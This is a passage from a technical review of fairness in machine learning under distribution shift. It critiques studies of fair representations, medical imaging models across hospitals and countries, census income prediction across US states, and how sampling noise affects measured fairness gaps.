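Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, doubt that hiding the group from a representation helps accuracy. They divide an image's features into those the disease causes, such as a skin lesion, and those related to the group, such as skin colour. Data are "unbiased" if the group features add nothing to the prediction once the disease features are known. A fair representation is "effective" if it removes group information that an ordinary network would keep, and "harmless" if it keeps everything in the test inputs that helps predict the label. They argue that it can't be both when training and test data have the same distribution:

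1. An ordinary network keeps group information only if that information helps predict the label, so an effective method needs biased training data.
2. A representation that is independent of the group can use only the disease features. It is therefore harmless only if the group features are useless in the test data, which means the test data are unbiased.
3. Data with a single distribution can't be both biased and unbiased.

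Step 2 is not always true. Suppose a blood marker is 1 in healthy men, 2 in ill men and healthy women, and 3 in ill women, and the disease is equally common in both sexes. Subtracting the healthy level for the patient's sex gives a feature that predicts the disease perfectly but contains no information about sex, even though sex is used to calculate it. If an ordinary network would have kept information about sex, this representation is both effective and harmless.

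Discarding information can't improve the best possible predictor for the same population, so any gain there is possible only because data is limited. Jones and colleagues accept that a fairness constraint could help in that case by steering an undertrained network away from irrelevant features. The theorem doesn't quantify the loss in accuracy, so even a negligible loss counts as harm.

The experiments cover 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. They compare ordinary training with an adversary that hides the group and with CFair, which hides it within each label class. Some training sets were left unchanged, while in others half of group 1's positive images were blurred, removed or mislabelled. The test images were never altered.

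With unchanged training data, the adversary lowered accuracy or left it about the same in both groups. With blurred images, it raised accuracy for group 1, but only when a network could easily predict the group from the image. It gave little benefit when positives were missing or mislabelled. When the group was hard to predict, the adversary substantially lowered accuracy in both groups, possibly because features of the group and the disease were difficult to separate. Hiding the group separately within each label class gave the same pattern.

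Blum and Stangl's theorem covers both missing and mislabelled positives, but Jones and colleagues' result doesn't contradict it. Jones and colleagues did not test equal true positive rates alone, the one constraint that repairs both biases. Matching within label classes targets equalized odds, which can't repair mislabelling. There may also have been little to repair, because in Blum and Stangl's model, removing half of the positives changes the unconstrained classifier only if more than a third of labels contradict the best rule. Blum and Stangl's classifier can also use a separate rule for each group, which is impossible if the representation hides the group.

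Jones and colleagues used one adversary weight for all datasets, so tuning it for each dataset might have prevented some of the damage. A parity constraint may also help more when bias is stronger, as in Makar and D'Amour's test, where matching the sexes on weighted data gave the best accuracy under the largest shifts.

Jones and colleagues note that a proper test requires unbiased data, and that anyone who had such data could train on it instead. But a sample too small for training may still be large enough to choose between two trained classifiers. If the two disagree about 20% of applicants, testing them on 1,000 correctly labelled people from the target domain measures the difference in accuracy with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

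## Where have fair models failed on data from new places?

Most of the shifts described so far were artificial. Researchers resampled a dataset, rotated its images or deleted some of its values, so they knew exactly what had changed. Real hospitals and regions usually differ in several ways at once, and researchers don't know what all the differences are.

### Skin photographs from four countries

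Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a network on 12,024 dermatology cases from 17 sites in two US states. The network uses a patient's photographs, age and sex to predict one of 26 common skin conditions or "other". They tested it, without retraining, on patients in Colombia and at skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. They measured fairness by accuracy parity, counting a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the network's top three.

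| Age | US accuracy (%) | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5 | 81.9 | 87.5 |
| 30–44 | 88.4 | 80.2 | 77.6 |
| 45–64 | 88.9 | 74.7 | 68.4 |
| 65–89 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 66.2 |
| Largest gap | 1.1 | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| Standard error of that gap | 2.7 | 3.8 | 1.0 |

The last row follows from the number of patients in the two groups. The gap in Australia and New Zealand is far too large to be sampling noise, and the Colombian gap is more than three times its standard error. The US figure is less certain because only 194 patients in the US test set were 65 or older, so a true gap of 5 points could have gone unnoticed. The network had no parity constraint, but its US results looked fair enough to make one seem unnecessary.

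Other gaps differed less between the two countries. The gap between women and men was about one point in both the US and Colombia. The gap between skin types was 6 points in the US and 5.5 in Colombia, but the US test set had only 53 patients with the two darkest types, too few to tell whether the gap changed.

### What had changed between the clinics

To find out why the age gap grew, Schrouff and colleagues tested each part of the data separately:

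1. They drew a causal graph in which age and sex affect both the condition and the photographs, and the condition affects the photographs.
2. For each variable, they weighted the patients so that its causes had the same distribution in both places.
3. They compared the weighted averages. A significant difference suggests that the move changes that variable directly, and not only through its causes.

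Photographs have too many pixels for this comparison, so they used the outputs of a network trained to recognise the conditions.

The Colombian patients were older (a median of 44, against 40 in the US), and older people have different skin conditions. The weights remove this effect of age, but 3 of the 27 labels were still either more common or less common in Colombia than age and sex would predict. In Australia and New Zealand, 25 of the 27 labels differed. The photographs also differed between the US and Colombia among patients with the same age, sex and condition. For example, older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, typically had three photographs each in the US and five in Colombia, though the Colombian figure comes from only 18 cases.

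When the tests compared US data with itself, they raised false alarms 2% to 8.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. But finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists, because the tests compare only averages and need many patients. They also assume the labels are correct. Biopsies confirmed some of the Australian and New Zealand diagnoses, whereas the US diagnoses came from clinicians' opinions.

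The age mix, the base rates and the inputs within each label class all changed together, so methods built for one kind of shift do not work. Tachet des Combes and colleagues' weights correct for new base rates only if each condition's features have the same distribution in both places. Reweighting for covariate shift works only if the same photograph implies the same chance of each condition in both places. Singh and colleagues' rule for choosing stable inputs would leave the network with no inputs.

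Schumann and colleagues propose matching features within every combination of group and label when the target data are labelled. In the Colombian data, this would leave an average of only about six adults per combination, because 1,299 adults would be split across 216 combinations of four age bands, two sexes and 27 labels.

More varied training data helped only a little. When Schrouff and colleagues trained on the US, Australian and New Zealand cases together, overall accuracy in Colombia came closer to accuracy in the training countries, but the age gap in Colombia was still 11.4 points.

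### A correction that backfired

Their second test used data from one Boston hospital. A network used the first 24 hours of intensive care records to predict whether a patient would stay for more than three days. The source data came from 17,641 patients in general units, and the target data came from 10,442 patients in cardiac units.

The accuracy gap between women and men grew from 1 to 2.7 points, and the demographic parity gap grew from 0.002 to 0.016. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but the ranking of the groups changed. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among those with the lowest accuracy in the general units and the highest in the cardiac units.

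Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds between age groups in the general units. There, the equalized odds gap (the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates) fell to almost zero, and the accuracy gap fell to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain such a rise with this many patients. The rise probably comes from the reversed pattern, since a correction that helps 45- to 64-year-olds in general units may add to an advantage they already have in cardiac ones. An adjustment for demographic parity also worked in the general units but slightly widened the gap in the cardiac units, to 0.078.

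They trace the failure to the reason for admission, which was not an input to the network. This reason influences which patients enter each unit, what other illnesses they have and how doctors treat them. The tests detected direct changes in age, sex, five other illnesses and treatments, but not in laboratory results or length of stay.

### Chest X-rays from six datasets

In a much larger test, *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston. The methods were ordinary training, resampling, Group-DRO, weight averaging, and adversarial training to remove group information either overall or within each label class. The labels were an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung and "no finding". External data came from California, Maryland (two datasets), Spain and Vietnam.

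The criterion was equal false negative rates (equal opportunity) for the three diseases and equal false positive rates for "no finding". In both cases, the error is telling an ill patient that nothing is wrong.

Yang and colleagues measured how much information about the group a network's features contained by freezing them and training a logistic regression to predict age, sex or race from them. Networks whose features predicted these attributes more accurately also had larger parity gaps. The correlation was between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five combinations of label and attribute that they highlight. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the networks used the information, because a classifier's output may not depend on all of its input.

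The fairness methods did well on data from the same source as their training data. An ordinary network's false negative rate for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Group-DRO and adversarial training could close this gap with similar accuracy. The fairer networks tended to have larger calibration gaps, as expected from the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues.

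Networks that were accurate on the original data usually stayed accurate on the external data, but fair networks often did not stay fair. The correlation between fairness gaps on the original and external data was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age. It was −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, so networks that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair on the external data. Of 16 combinations of label and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three more had a positive one below 0.5, so in half of the cases a hospital would have learned little from the developer's fairness figures.

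Yang and colleagues explain changes in the gap with a simple identity:

external gap = home gap + change in one group's error rate − change in the other's.

In one example, a network trained on the Californian data was tested on the data from Boston. Its false positive rates for "no finding" were nearly equal for women and men in the Californian data. In Boston the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points after rounding. The identity shows how much each group's rate contributed to the gap, but it doesn't explain why the rate rose more for women. The paper's tests found that the datasets differed in disease rates and image features, both overall and within most groups, and these differences are possible causes.

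### Choosing a network without external data

A developer has to pick one network before seeing any external patients. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making that choice, after excluding networks much less accurate than the best ordinary one. For each rule, they measured how much larger the chosen network's external gap was than the smallest gap available, across 42 combinations of dataset, label and attribute.

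Picking the network whose features revealed least about the group led to smaller external gaps, on average, than picking the one with the smallest gap at the original site. Among training methods, the adversary that hides the group overall did best. These results are the strongest evidence so far that removing group information from a representation can help in new places. They temper the doubts of Jones and colleagues, who tested the same kind of adversary but not on data from a new hospital.

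I would still hesitate to treat the rule as settled.

 

Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for these comparisons, but 42 results per method are too few to support such small values. They apparently counted 1,000 resamples of the same results as separate observations. Some of the 42 gaps are also very noisy. For example, only 0.7% of the 6,354 Vietnamese images, about 44, show a collapsed lung. If the network misses 30% of them, the gap between the miss rates for women and men has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

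Noise in the measured gaps may explain part of the rule's success. A parity gap for a rare disease is calculated from a few hundred ill patients, whereas everyone's X-ray can be used to measure how much the features reveal. A developer who picks the network with the smallest of 216 measured gaps will therefore sometimes pick one whose gap was small by chance.

### Income predictions across states and years

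In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built new datasets from a US census survey, covering all 50 states and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018. In the main task, a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, and the criterion is demographic parity between White and Black people.

On the national data for 2018, a model without a fairness constraint had a gap of 17.7 points and an accuracy of 81.7%. Setting a separate threshold for each group reduced the gap to 0.3 points and lowered accuracy to 79.2%. The representation method that Zemel and colleagues proposed in 2013 reduced the gap only to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy to 78.7%. Ding and colleagues had copied its settings from a tutorial on the Adult dataset, so better tuning might have helped.

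They then trained models in one state, with and without adjusted thresholds, and tested them in the other 49. Accuracy and parity could each improve or worsen, and a model that satisfied demographic parity in its training state often violated it in others. This is unsurprising, since approval rates depend on who lives in each state. But models adjusted for equal opportunity were just as unpredictable. A change in base rates alone would not break equal opportunity, so the relation between inputs and income, or the mix of inputs among high earners, must also have differed between states.

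Some of the variation between states is probably noise. The average state's test set has about 6,500 people. If 1% of them are Black and the model gives 30% of that group a positive prediction, the standard error of that rate is almost 6 points. The national figures have margins of only about 0.3 points.

Models transferred better across time than across places. A national model trained on 2014 data was slightly less accurate on 2018 data, but its parity gap hardly changed, with or without a fairness constraint. Ding and colleagues do not establish why. Four years is a short time, and opposite changes in different states could also cancel out in the national gap.

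### Why the old Adult results are weak evidence

More than 300 fairness papers have used the Adult dataset, including those that introduced LAFTR and CFair. Its data come from a single 1994 survey, so researchers can't use it to test how a model performs in a later year.

The $50,000 cut-off causes a less obvious problem. In 1994, 76% of people had incomes below it, as did 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A model that predicts a low income for every woman is therefore right 89% of the time. An ordinary logistic regression was 92.7% accurate for women and 91.4% accurate for Black people, compared with 85% overall, whereas in most applications predictions are less accurate for the disadvantaged group.

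Ding and colleagues recovered the original incomes and moved the cut-off. Enforcing either demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy considerably more near $25,000 than near $50,000. A method that loses almost no accuracy on Adult may therefore lose a lot on a more balanced problem. At high cut-offs, there were so few high earners that the confidence intervals for equal opportunity were too wide to compare methods usefully.

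A larger dataset reduces sampling noise but not the disparity itself. The gap in true positive rates between White and Black people was 11.5 points in the 1994 data and 14.8 points in the 2018 data, which included 32 times as many people. The 2018 gap is certainly not noise, but the increase may be, because the standard error of the 1994 figure is about 4 points if a tenth of the test set is Black.

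### When transfer itself reduces fairness

Lan and Huan (2017), in *Discriminatory Transfer*, found that parity can get worse as a direct result of borrowing from another population. Their data describe 1,994 US communities, and the task is to predict which have high crime rates. They split the communities into two populations, for example by median house income, and trained a linear model on one. A second model, for the other population, minimised

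squared error + λ × (squared distance between its weights and the first model's weights).

They measure fairness as the ratio of true positive rates between communities with a large African American population and the rest, with 1 as the ideal. They call this an equalized odds ratio, but it covers only equal opportunity. As λ rose from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², which increased borrowing, accuracy improved but the ratio moved away from 1. The same happened with all four ways of splitting the communities, and with a method that trains both models together.

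Madras and colleagues transferred something different in their experiment, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with this one. Their LAFTR features made predictions fairer on ten new medical labels.

| | Lan and Huan | Madras and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | the population | the label |
| What stayed the same | the label | the population |
| What the second model received | the first model's weights | features from a frozen encoder |
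| Fairness term in training | none | adversary for equalized odds |

The last row probably matters most. In the main experiment, the first model was very unfair to its own population, with a ratio of 0.29, so the second model borrowed from a biased source. Lan and Huan also tried a fairer first model, with a ratio of 0.98. Fairness still fell at first as borrowing increased, but then recovered while accuracy continued to rise. However, the fairer first model was only 61% accurate, compared with 80% for the unfair one.

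Lan and Huan conjecture that transfer may rule out fair models, but a shortage of training data could be a simpler explanation. The second model had to learn 122 weights from fewer than 200 communities. With little borrowing, its predictions were probably close to random, and random predictions have equal true positive rates across groups. As the model improved, those rates could differ more. When Lan and Huan swapped the two populations, they saw similar trends but found the results too unstable to report.

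*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* lists discriminatory transfer under methods for new tasks, although Lan and Huan describe their setting as domain adaptation. Neither experiment shows how a fairness-trained encoder behaves when the population changes, which a lender entering a new market needs to know.

### Pretrained models

Pretrained models learn from far more images than most hospitals can label, which might make their performance more consistent across places, but few people have checked. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) notes evaluations that include no fairness metric. Fairness testing is also uncommon beyond pretrained models. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies of fetal ultrasound, of which 27 used data from a new centre and only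 11 compared groups of mothers. Five of those 11 found significant accuracy gaps of more than 5 points, and no study had prospectively tested a remedy.

In the most extensive test, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and their reports without disease labels. On 666 Californian images, it diagnosed about as well as radiologists, but its false negative rates differed more between groups than the radiologists' rates did. On Spanish data with 48 findings, the gap between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 of them, and the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45.

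Yang and colleagues suggest that demographic information in the features may be responsible, since a simple classifier could predict age and sex from them easily and race fairly well. CheXzero had no parity constraint, and the Spanish findings have no comparable figures from its source-domain data, so the test doesn't show how much the change of location contributed.

*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* compares a model's predictions of prolonged opioid use on its development data and on new patients from the US veterans' health system. AUROC fell and the differences between subgroups grew, with patients who had depression or earlier exposure to opioids among the worst affected. Retraining did not remove the differences. The paper attributes the changes to the higher rate of prolonged use among veterans, but this can't be the whole cause. If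 only the base rate within each subgroup had changed, the subgroup's AUROC would have stayed the same, for the same reason that equalized odds does. The inputs of users or non-users must have changed too.

The choice of metric can also mislead. The F1 score combines precision and the true positive rate. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) reports that a version of MedCLIP had an F1 score of 71.1% for young men and 52.0% for young women. GLoRIA, another model, scored between 47.1% and 50.9% in every group, so it was more equal mainly because it did badly for everyone. F1 also depends on base rates, so the lender's original classifier has an F1 of 83% in group 0 and 71% in group 1 even though it satisfies equalized odds.

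A model's performance may also vary with equipment rather than with demographic group. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) found mostly small differences in AUROC by age, sex and race, but larger ones between makes of scanner on two types of brain scan. Most of the pretraining data came from Siemens machines. If hospitals that serve different groups own different scanners, the gap between scanners becomes a demographic gap as well.

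### How much of a measured gap is noise?

Chance could explain the gaps between the sexes in CheXzero's Spanish results if the findings are rare, but it is less likely to explain the gaps between age groups. Suppose a finding has 100 cases, half of them women, and the model misses 30% in both sexes. The measured gap has a standard error of 9 points, so it exceeds 5 points more than half of the time. For findings that rare, chance alone would produce a count like the observed 31 out of 48 with a sex gap above 5 points. With 9 young and 23 old patients per finding, in line with the dataset's age mix, chance would produce an age gap above 20 points in about a quarter of findings, but 45 out of 48 had a gap that large.

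The largest individual gaps are less reliable. The largest gap between the sexes was 24.1 points, for a finding with 102 cases. Yang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0, but if the cases were split evenly between women and men, the margin would be at least 12 points either way, even before accounting for this gap being picked as the largest of 48. The largest age gap was 100 points, for breathing tubes in the neck, and may depend on a handful of young patients.

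Training also adds noise. In *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*, Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on younger patients, older patients or a mixture. With 100 positive X-rays, their specialist model had an average precision of 0.60 when trained on younger patients, 0.64 when trained on older patients and 0.54 when trained on the mixture. The mixture unexpectedly did worse than either group alone, possibly because of an unlucky training run. As Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues acknowledge, their intervals don't cover this possibility because they come from resampling test patients. Schrouff and colleagues, by contrast, trained each network ten times but tested all ten versions on the same patients, so the spread of their results leaves out sampling noise.

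A permutation test is a simple safeguard against sampling noise. It shuffles the group labels many times and counts how often chance produces a gap as large as the real one. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a lung cancer study, used 1,000 permutations to test for differences in true and false positive rates, and found a significant difference in true positive rates between treatment centres.

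No test can make up for too few patients. A hospital needs about 1,050 ill patients in each group to measure a gap in true positive rates with a standard error of 2 percentage points when the rates are near 70%. If 5% of its patients have the disease, that means 21,000 patients per group.
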